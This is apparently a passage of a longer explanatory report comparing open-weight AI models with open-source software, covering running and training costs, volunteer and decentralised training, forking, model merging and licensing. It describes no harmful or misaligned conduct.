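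Compatibility is a smaller problem for models than it was for Munich, because an application can often switch models with little extra work. Support may be a larger one. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public authorities need documented handling of their data and a supplier they can hold liable. A file of weights comes with neither, although a hosting company could sell both, as Red Hat did for Linux.

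### The cost of running a model

A copied program costs almost nothing to run. Someone who installs LibreOffice uses a computer they already own, and writing one more letter adds almost nothing to the electricity bill. A language model has to do a large calculation for every token it produces, with roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 74 trillion operations. The hardware also has to keep all 671 billion weights in fast memory, which takes 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, many times what an ordinary PC has.

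The chips that run AI models cost least per answer when they stay busy. A large host can process requests from many customers together, so the chips fetch the weights from memory once for all of them. A small company that buys its own chips also pays for the hours they sit idle. Large hosts therefore have a cost advantage with models that they never had with office software. Competition between hosts can push an open model's price down towards the cost of renting chips, but not far below it for long.

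Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates these costs. Its price per token was roughly half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about 130 million tokens on the tests of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Taboga reports that running all the tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, only 29 percent less than the $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days of the launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing capacity, a problem that a company offering a program for download seldom has.

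### What keeps open models out of production

Mozilla, which ran its 2026 survey with the research firm SlashData, campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate the 12-point gap between open and closed models in reaching production. The survey also asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult to use:

| Difficulty | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
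| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulties | 12% |

Mozilla blames a lack of good tools rather than a lack of money. In a comparison covering 954 professional developers, larger companies did better at getting closed models into production, but size made little difference for open ones. Developers who had given up open models named cost about as often as those who still used them, but were more likely to name operational problems.

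This supports Mozilla's explanation, but cost is still the most common complaint, and better tools would not remove the need for expensive chips. Organisations that adopted open-source software also faced problems with maintenance, security and support. Companies such as Red Hat built businesses on solving these problems, and companies that host open models could do the same.

### Whether open and closed products serve different users

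Taboga expects open and closed models to coexist, as open and closed software have for three decades. Taboga mainly argues that distribution, bundled tools and switching costs protect established companies even when comparable weights are free, and adds that open and closed products serve different users. Open-source software suited organisations that had their own engineers, wanted to inspect or repair the code, or needed so many copies that licence fees mattered. Most other customers wanted a finished product with documentation, training and support. Similarly, some organisations need to fine-tune a model on private data or run it on their own machines, but doing so requires chips, specialist staff and a way to test and monitor the results. Taboga thinks only a small part of the market can manage this and the rest cannot use the weights.

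This division is not clear-cut. Customers who cannot run a model themselves can buy access to an open one from a hosting company, as they would with a closed one. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both kinds, so the choice often depends on the task rather than the user. Customers also switch when the saving is large enough. Taboga mentions the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

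Taboga also argues that cheap components enlarge the whole market, leaving room for both kinds of product. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, while their share of the total fell from 64 to 23 percent. Unix companies also sold more systems in 2000 than in 1995 despite losing share, but Linux later replaced Unix even on the largest machines. So growing sales do not show that closed models will keep a market of their own.

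## Volunteer production and the cost of a base model

A language model costs more to run than an ordinary program and far more to create. Volunteers wrote much of the early Linux kernel on their own PCs, although companies later employed most of its developers. Whether volunteers could produce a base model this way depends on what made volunteer development possible for software.

### Benkler's conditions for peer production

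In peer production, many people work on something together but choose their own tasks, without a manager or a price to direct them. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler tried to explain why it exists in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002). He recounts the economist Ronald Coase's argument from the 1930s that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as those of agreeing on contracts and enforcing them. A firm does the work instead when managing employees costs less. Free software didn't fit Coase's account of either markets or firms, because most programmers chose their projects without following prices or orders.

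Benkler's explanation is that people know their own talents and interests better than a manager does. If a programmer at one company would be the best person to improve another company's program, the second company will still use its own, less suitable employee unless the outsider's advantage exceeds the cost of hiring them. This loss disappears if both programmers can work on both companies' code. In a 2001 draft of the article, Benkler expresses the gain as P₁ + P₂ < P₁₊₂, where P₁ and P₂ are what the two companies produce separately and P₁₊₂ is what the same people produce when they can all work on everything.

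For volunteer production to work, a project has to meet three conditions. It must be modular, meaning that people can produce its parts independently and at different times. Most of the parts must be small, so that someone with little time or enthusiasm can still contribute. Joining the parts and rejecting bad ones must also take little effort. One of Benkler's examples is a NASA project in which tens of thousands of people marked craters on images of Mars, some for only five minutes at a time. Several people marked the same images, so the organisers could average out mistakes. A novel is a poor candidate because its chapters have to fit together.

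Benkler also assumes that the necessary equipment is cheap and widely owned. Companies had controlled most publishing for more than 150 years because it required printing presses or broadcasting stations, but by 2002 an inexpensive PC could do much of the same work. That left human creativity as the main scarce resource, and peer production is good at finding it. Benkler did not expect peer production to replace firms or markets, or to be more efficient than them in every case.

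The Linux kernel meets these conditions well. It has largely separate parts, such as file systems, networking and the drivers that operate particular devices. Someone who finds a bug in their network card's driver can fix it without understanding how the kernel manages memory, and the fix may be a single line. They send it to the maintainer of that part, who reviews it and, if they accept it, passes it up towards Torvalds. Reviewing changes takes maintainers a lot of time, but much less than writing everything themselves.

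Work on Wikipedia is even easier to divide. Its articles are mostly independent, and a reader can correct a date in a few seconds. The change appears immediately, and another editor can reverse a bad one with a click. According to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), the feature that all successful peer production shares is some process for accepting or rejecting contributions.

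### Why one training run is hard to share

Training a model also involves many small pieces of work. Developers can copy the model onto many machines and give each one a different batch of text. Each machine calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the errors on its batch. Before the next step, the machines combine their gradients and apply the same update, so all copies stay identical. If a volunteer sent in a gradient a week late, it would be based on weights that the others had already changed. The pieces are small enough to meet Benkler's second condition, but they don't meet the first because nobody can produce them independently.

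This is also why developers train large models in data centres. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that a training step cannot finish until every machine has finished, so one slow or broken chip delays all the others. Meta used 16,384 chips to train the largest Llama 3 model and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Over a home connection of a few hundred megabits a second, exchanging gradients once can take tens of minutes, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second.

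Volunteers would also be contributing the use of their graphics cards rather than their skills. The advantage of peer production is that it matches people with the tasks they do best. Pooling graphics cards does little of this, because a card does the same arithmetic whoever owns it, though it may save money or make a group independent of large companies.

Other parts of AI development suit volunteers better. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how community groups built datasets, software libraries and tests that much of the field now uses. EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a large collection of text, and LAION assembled billions of links to captioned images. Some of the resulting models, including OpenCLIP, which matches images with text, equalled or beat similar closed models at release, but the groups trained them largely on publicly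 owned supercomputers. Developers can also train some components separately and combine them later, though this usually requires a finished base model.

### The computing needed for one model

The standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, or weight, and calculating how to change the weights takes about four more per weight. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only the weights it uses count.

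Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One graphics card that sustains 4 × 10¹³ operations a second would take about 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 5,000 years. Five thousand volunteers with such cards would need a year, if no card broke down or had to wait for another.

Leading models need more computation than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is 16 times the example above and would take the same card about 79,000 years. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A commenter points out that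 Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. If renting one costs $2 an hour, training the 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $9 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations roughly $140 million. Staff, data, failed experiments and later improvements would add to these costs.

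### Models that public bodies and charities paid for

The first large community model was BLOOM, which the BigScience project released in 2022. The company Hugging Face led the project, and more than 1,000 researchers took part. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which required about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. The training took three and a half months on 384 chips of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and the grant of computing time was worth an estimated €3 million. BLOOM was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 but did worse on many English tests. Volunteers chose data, discussed languages and wrote evaluations in dozens of working groups, while a small engineering team ran the training, which was harder to divide.

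The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the fully open OLMo models. The larger version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Ai2 reported that it performed almost as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which was trained on about six times as much text. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to support open models. By the estimate above, that would pay for about one training run of 10²⁶ operations and leave almost nothing for salaries.

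The example of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens describes Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, with up to 4,096 chips. Mozilla praises the consortium for publishing the weights, data and training code. On tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was more than a year old when Apertus came out. Apertus was weaker in mathematics and programming.

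Public projects in Europe have often been too small to compete. Tan and colleagues list models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian, Italian and French that relied mainly on public computing grants. The models served speakers of those languages, but dividing the grants among so many projects left none with enough computing power to train a leading model. European funders have since turned to broader multilingual projects, of which OpenEuroLLM is the largest.

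### Training over the internet

Several groups have tried to train models without a supercomputer. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run in which volunteers pooled consumer hardware equivalent to about four servers, each with eight data-centre chips. In 22 days they finished a job that would have taken one such server more than three months. The company Prime Intellect allowed only approved participants to join when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100 chips in different places. It completed the model at the end of 2024.

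In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* what they called the largest run of this kind. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable equipment could take part. Their method reduces communication in four ways.

1. Each participant trains its own copy for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, before communicating at all. It then calculates how far its weights have moved.
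2. It divides these changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block.
3. It rounds each of those to two bits and adds 12 bits to record its position. A block that would normally take 131,072 bits takes 896, a reduction of 146 times.
4. It saves most of what it left out and adds this to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes eventually get through.

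All participants download one another's changes, average them and start the next round from the same weights. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of their time on training. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was about 82 percent.

Benkler's third condition also requires an open run to have a way to reject bad contributions. Covenant's checking program measures whether a participant's changes reduce the model's errors by testing it on a small amount of text before and after applying them. It gives a negative score if the changes help more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, because this suggests copying. Checking therefore takes little computation and is largely automatic, which removes one of the obstacles to peer production.

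The participants differed from typical volunteers, however. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, and they earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. At least 70 took part over the run, but only about 17 contributed to an average round.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. This is a good result for the method because Llama 2 was trained on almost twice as much text, but Llama 2 was also nearly three years old by then. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, and an early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2 percent, about what guessing would give.

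Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis came closer to ordinary home computing. In July 2026 they reported on Pluralis-8B, which was trained over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Each machine holds only one of the model's seven consecutive stages. The system compresses the signals between stages about a hundredfold, and machines with the same stage average a small fraction of their weights in the background, so that none has to wait. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Training was 63 percent as efficient as on H100 chips in a data centre.

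The table compares these projects with the level that Kaplan gave. The operations come from the standard estimate.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Public supercomputer | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1/260 |
| Olmo 3 | Data centre | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/90 |
| Apertus | Public supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/16 |
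| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B | Internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/3,900 |

### Whether volunteers can catch up

People who expect internet training to catch up can point to its rapid growth, since Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had about 16 months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the largest models trained this way about a factor of 1,000 behind centralised training, but its list leaves out Covenant-72B. The gap is also smaller if the target is Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations, because Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of that.

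In spring 2020, hundreds of thousands of volunteers lent their computers to Folding@home, which simulates the movement of proteins, and their combined speed passed 10¹⁸ operations a second. In theory, that would be enough to train Apertus in 73 days. But Folding@home could give each computer a separate simulation, and it is much harder to make home computers work together on one model. At the combined speed of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B, a model like Apertus would take about 23 years to train, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 360 years.

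Reinforcement learning may be easier to share than pre-training. Many machines can work on practice problems separately and send back only their answers, while a smaller group of machines updates the weights. In *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute hardware to such a run for a 32-billion-parameter model, and argued that decentralised training could now reach the state of the art. The run started from a model that Alibaba had already trained, so it still depended on pre-training that Alibaba had paid for. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used 512 data-centre chips with fast connections between them, and again started from a Chinese company's base model.

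Better algorithms could reduce the computing volunteers need. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic credits algorithmic progress and reinforcement learning with extending what its models can do. But Anthropic does not publish all its methods, so a volunteer group would probably get a weaker model from 10²⁶ operations than Anthropic would. If the methods spread, other small groups would benefit too. backslashN worries that international agreements could then no longer control AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

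Motivation is also a problem. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that engineers can contribute to open-source software by giving only their time, while training a model also requires paying large bills for hardware and energy. Someone has to pay these bills before there is anything to use. Covenant pays participants, and Pluralis wants to give them a share in the model's value. No machine in Pluralis's system holds all the weights, so the network could charge for access to the finished model without releasing it. That might solve the problem of payment, but the model would not be open-weight, since nobody could download its weights.

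Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for data, fine-tuning and the running of models as well as pre-training, and they want publicly accountable institutions to maintain the results. They also point out that the companies running open models each keep their own records of use, so the developers cannot easily learn from failures.

Public funding has the better record so far. Apertus used 13 times as much computing as Covenant-72B and appeared half a year earlier. A large country's research budget could also cover a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $140 million. But the government would also have to pay for experiments before the run and a successor soon afterwards, and it would have to concentrate its funding, whereas European governments have tended to spread theirs around. No public project has yet produced a model that competes with the best closed ones.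 The strongest open-weight models come from companies, and RedMonk describes open weights as "a tactic, not a business model" for them.

### The cost of rebuilding open-source software

Open-source software was expensive to produce too. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that writing the most widely used open-source programs again from scratch would cost $4.15 billion, enough for about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at $140 million each. They estimated the labour needed from the amount of code and multiplied it by programmers' wages. They also estimated that if open-source software did not exist and every company that used it had to build its own version, the total cost would be $8.8 trillion.

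Those two figures differ because one program can be copied for any number of companies. Weights can be copied in the same way, which is a good argument for paying for a base model once and letting everyone use it. But the $4.15 billion was mostly labour, which many people and companies supplied over decades in amounts each could manage. A model's developer has to pay for most of the computing within a few months, and a half-finished training run is of little use.

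Models also lose value faster than software does. A Linux driver written in 2010 may still work today with small changes, and later programmers can add to it. BLOOM's weights are still free to download, but by 2025 developers had trained much smaller models from scratch that performed better.

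## Contributing back, forking and changing the licence

A Linux driver from 2010 stays useful because other programmers keep it working, with or without its author's help. They can send improvements to the project, and if they disagree with its owner, they can copy the code and develop it separately. Whether open weights allow the same depends on what outsiders can do with a downloaded model.

### One patch's route through the Linux kernel

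Suppose a laptop's touchpad stops responding after the machine wakes from sleep. Its owner, a programmer, finds that the driver never restarts the device.

1. The owner downloads the kernel's source code, adds the missing line, and checks that the touchpad now works.
2. Git, a program that tracks changes to code, turns the change into a patch, a short text that lists the lines removed and added. The owner adds an explanation and a signed statement of their right to contribute the code.
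3. A script supplied with the kernel lists the people responsible for touchpads. The owner e-mails the patch to them and to a public mailing list.
4. A reviewer points out that a similar touchpad has the same fault, and the owner sends a second version that covers both.
5. The maintainer accepts it into their own copy of the kernel, where automated systems test it together with other pending changes.
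6. Torvalds takes the change from the maintainer and includes it in the next version. New versions appear every nine or ten weeks.
7. Another team copies the fix into older versions that are still supported. Ubuntu, Red Hat and others include it in their updates, and it reaches people with the same touchpad who never knew what was wrong.

The owner could have kept the patch private, but would have had to reapply it to every new version and adapt it whenever someone changed the code around it. Once the patch is in the kernel, anyone who changes that code is expected to keep the touchpad working. So even selfish users have a reason to contribute.

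Contributors to Linux keep the copyright in their code, so changing the kernel's licence would require the consent of thousands of copyright holders or a great deal of rewriting. A company that owns a project can avoid this problem by choosing a permissive licence, which already allows closed versions, or by asking contributors to sign an agreement that lets it relicense their work.

### How forks restrain owners

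A company can change the terms for its next version, but in practice it cannot withdraw the permission it gave for earlier ones. Anyone who dislikes the new terms can keep developing the last version released under the old licence. The table lists four cases in which developers did this or left over a different dispute.

| Fork | Original and owner | What set it off | Early backers | What the owner did next |
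|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice, 2010 | OpenOffice.org, an office suite; Oracle | Oracle bought the previous owner, Sun, and contributors wanted independence | Red Hat, Novell, Google, Canonical | Stopped selling its version in 2011 and gave the code to the Apache Software Foundation |
| OpenSearch, 2021 | Elasticsearch, a search engine for companies' data; Elastic | Elastic dropped the Apache licence, mainly because Amazon sold the program as a service | Amazon, Red Hat, SAP, Capital One | Added an open-source licence again in 2024 |
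| OpenTofu, 2023 | Terraform, which sets up cloud servers; HashiCorp | HashiCorp adopted a licence that bars competing products | Spacelift, env0, Harness, Gruntwork | Kept the new licence and accused OpenTofu of copying code, which OpenTofu denied |
| Valkey, 2024 | Redis, a fast database; the company Redis | Redis dropped the permissive BSD licence | Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson, Snap | Added an open-source licence again in 2025 |

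Oracle lost most of OpenOffice's outside developers to LibreOffice, and OpenOffice never caught up after Oracle gave the project away. Valkey's backers announced their fork eight days after Redis changed its licence. They could move that fast because they had the complete source code and already employed people who worked on it.

Elastic and Redis both returned to open source with the AGPL, a copyleft licence that also covers online services. A company that lets people use a modified version over a network has to offer them that version's source code. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, had rejoined the company five months before it adopted the AGPL. In the account that Willison quotes, his colleagues were already discussing a return to open source, and he wanted his own new code to be open too.

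This suggests that forks put pressure on owners, but other explanations are possible. Elastic's founder said the restrictive licence had worked, because Amazon now had its own product under its own name and customers no longer confused the two. HashiCorp didn't reverse its decision, and IBM still agreed to buy it for $6.4 billion. Its challengers were also much smaller than Amazon, which backed both forks that preceded a return to open source.

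### Whether outsiders can contribute to a model or fork it

Nobel and colleagues argue in their Lawfare essay that open weights don't allow real contributions or real forks. They describe training as compression that loses information, so nobody can recover the data from the weights, much as nobody can reconstruct a recipe exactly from a cake. They add that even small changes would have to be redone whenever the underlying model advanced.

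They are mostly right about contributions. People do send corrections to a model's documentation and to the software that runs it, but a developer has no good way to accept a stranger's changes to the weights. A maintainer could read the few lines of the touchpad patch, but fine-tuning can change billions of numbers slightly, so the developer would have to test the whole model again to find out what else had changed.

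Improvements therefore seldom make it back to the original model. Weaknesses also spread only from a parent model to its descendants, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). Because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, hostile prompts developed against the parent often work on its descendants too.

The claim about forks is too strong. People commonly fork software because they object to a choice the original developer made, and the search company Perplexity modified DeepSeek's R1 for the same reason. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions on subjects that are censored in China.

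Developers can also change a model's abilities much more deeply by continuing its pre-training on new data. Willison reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, which accepts images, by training the text-only K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2's weights were public, so another company could have done the same. K2 uses 32 billion weights per token, so by the standard estimate the extra training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour per H100 chip.

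Developers can partly change even the architecture of a released model. Nvidia removed and replaced parts of Llama 3.1 405B, then trained the resulting 253-billion-parameter model to recover lost abilities. Nobel and colleagues could fairly answer that Nvidia still depended on Meta for the original model and could not have rebuilt Llama from its training data.

Software forks can also remain dependent on the original project. Nobel and colleagues mention Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, which Microsoft and Brave use as the base for their own browsers. Both companies have the full source code, but Google still has great influence over how the web develops. Having the code gives a competitor the right to develop it independently, but this is only practical if someone has the resources to do the owner's work.

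### Why a fine-tune does not carry over to the next version

When a new version of Linux comes out, Git can usually reapply an old patch by finding the lines around the change. It asks for help only if someone has altered the same lines. A developer who has fine-tuned a model can also calculate the change they made:

Δ = W(fine-tuned) − W(old base)

Here W stands for all the weights, and Δ is the difference at each position. Adding Δ to the weights of the next base model normally fails if the developer trained that model from scratch. The new model may have more or larger layers, in which case Δ and the new weights are lists of different lengths.

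Even when the old and new models are the same size, a change to the old one's weights may not work on the new one. Suppose one unit in the old model responds strongly to French text and its neighbour to computer code, and in the new model they have swapped roles. The two arrangements can give exactly the same answers if the connections are swapped too. But a change meant to adjust how the old model handles French would affect how the new one handles code. A layer of 1,000 interchangeable units has more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ equivalent arrangements, and random starting weights help determine which one training produces. Separately trained models also differ in more than the order of their units.

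Fine-tuning changes can transfer to a new version of a model if it was developed from the old one, because most positions in the weights keep their roles. In 2025, researchers had some success adding the changes from Llama 3.0's fine-tuning to the base model of Llama 3.1. Usually, though, a developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model and test the result again. A company that has kept its dataset can do this fairly cheaply. In this respect the dataset is the fine-tuner's source code, and someone who downloaded only the fine-tuned weights cannot repeat the work.

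### Merging models and FlexOlmo

Fine-tunes of the same base can often be combined without further training. If one developer has improved a model's mathematics and another its German, the simplest method adds a part of each change to the original:

W(merged) = W(base) + a × Δ(mathematics) + b × Δ(German)

The numbers a and b set how much of each change to include. The method works best when the changes affect different weights or push them in the same direction. Otherwise one skill may weaken the other, so some merging methods discard small changes and resolve conflicts between the larger ones. People on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have merged models from many contributors in this way. This is a form of collaboration, but contributors learn whether their changes are compatible only by testing the merged model.

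FlexOlmo, which Ai2 presented in July 2025, is designed to accept later additions. It starts with a model trained on public text. Each contributing organisation copies this model and trains a new block of weights, called an expert, on its own data, while the original expert stays fixed. Because all the contributors train alongside the same fixed expert, the new experts work together even though the contributors never exchange data. A router, a small component assembled from parts that the contributors also train, selects which experts to use for each token.

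Ai2 tested FlexOlmo models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the experts raised the average score by 41 percent over the public model alone, and the method did 10.1 percent better than earlier ways of merging models. If a contributor later withdraws, the operator can remove that contributor's expert without retraining the rest.

FlexOlmo comes much closer to a pull request than fine-tuning does. People can work independently, and a maintainer can test, accept or remove each contribution. But the experts work only with the base model they were trained with, so replacing it would mean retraining them. FlexOlmo also needs someone to pay for the shared model and organise the contributions. The developers of the leading open-weight models have not adopted such a system for outside contributors.

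### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face asks people who upload a model to record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to trace family trees among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of the 18 that came directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. The other 128 all descended from just two of the fine-tunes.

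Developers therefore build on one another's work as well as on the original model. But a large number of derivatives is little evidence that improvements return to the original. IBM did not have to adopt any of those 146 models, and a quantised copy makes a model more convenient to use without adding new abilities.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. They found a growing group of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4 percent, went to a community that prepares models for LM Studio, a program for running them on a PC. DeepSeek's own uploads had 9.6 percent and those of Alibaba's Qwen team 4.6 percent.

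The intermediaries depend on a small number of companies for new base models, and many users depend on the intermediaries for versions that fit their computers. Outsiders have also become less able to rebuild the models they use. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

Laufer and colleagues found that derived models tended to have more permissive or copyleft licences than their parents, although they had expected restrictive terms to persist. Models derived from Llama 3, for instance, often carried the Apache licence. Sometimes the new licence contradicted the terms of the original. Elastic changed the terms for its own code, whereas someone who fine-tunes Llama has no right to remove Meta's conditions.

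The problem continues when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) covers 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, and traces the use of popular models in projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In 35.5 percent of the steps from model to application, the application had a permissive licence that left out restrictions that came with the model.

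Permissive licences normally require a copy of the licence and a copyright notice, but even large companies often leave out one or both. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets with permissive labels from 15 prominent organisations and found that only seven had both. Mistakes are hard to trace because, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

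### When model makers change their terms

Relicensing has a close counterpart in AI. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can keep the next model closed or release it under stricter terms.

Meta has partly reversed its policy of openness. It launched Llama in February 2023 and spent the following year presenting openness as its strategy. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta then released Muse Spark in spring 2026 without public weights. *Life After Llama* notes that the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and that Meta did not even disclose its size.

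On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on data from the larger Muse Spark models. It came more than a year after Meta's previous open model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). RedMonk described the weights as still to come, but Willison (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026) ran the model on his own computer that day. He called its Apache licence an improvement on the old Llama terms. Meta also promised to release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (*Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

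Meta kept that promise on October 15 with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, says the company gave the model extra safety training because people would run it without Meta's other safeguards. Meta released it under "limited commercial terms" rather than Glimmer's Apache licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says these terms let many developers use it free of charge. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) says Meta already had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intended to keep closed.

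Moonshot kept publishing weights but tightened its terms. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the permissive MIT licence with an added requirement that companies display the name "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the licence for K3, released a year later, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over twelve months.

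Moonshot has much the same conflict with hosting companies that Elastic had with Amazon. Moonshot pays for the training, while a hosting company can sell the finished model without sharing that cost. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price. That is consistent with a licence that limits competition, though the cost of running such a large model may also explain it.

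Other developers have changed their licensing in different ways. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The restriction also covers models derived from Devstral 2. RedMonk reports that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence, but put the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under restrictive terms.

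A fork protects users much less from these changes than it did with Redis. Valkey's developers started from the latest code and could match Redis's new features one at a time. Someone who rejects the K3 licence can continue from K2, but would have to pay for a great deal of training to match K3. Meanwhile, Moonshot would be working on the next model.

Competing models put more pressure on model developers than forks do. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen offered serious alternatives. People building applications can often switch models with little work, so they may not need a fork of the old one. This protects them only while several companies keep releasing good models. Redis users could have continued to maintain its code even if no competing database had existed.

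### Doubts about copyright in weights

Copyleft depends on copyright. Someone who distributes a modified program without sharing it on the same terms loses the licence's permission to copy it, and the copyright holder can sue them.

RedMonk points out that it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, and no court has yet resolved the question. US copyright requires a human author, which an appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture. Engineers write the training program, but an automatic process sets the weights. Developers could argue that they shape the result by choosing the data and the training method, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light although a camera records the image.

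Suppose one company publishes a model under a share-alike licence, a second accepts the terms and passes the weights on, and a third improves them and sells a closed version. If copyright protects the weights, the first company can sue the third. Without copyright or some similar right, the third company never needed permission to use the weights, so the share-alike condition does not bind it. The first company may still have a contract with the second, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it.

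Model makers have prepared for this uncertainty. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence is an agreement that people accept by clicking a button or using the model, and it grants rights under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights". *Don't Trust the Label* advises owners who need others to comply to use contracts or to control who can download the files. These measures work best on the first recipient. They also make a model less open, because a stranger can no longer simply copy it and pass it on.

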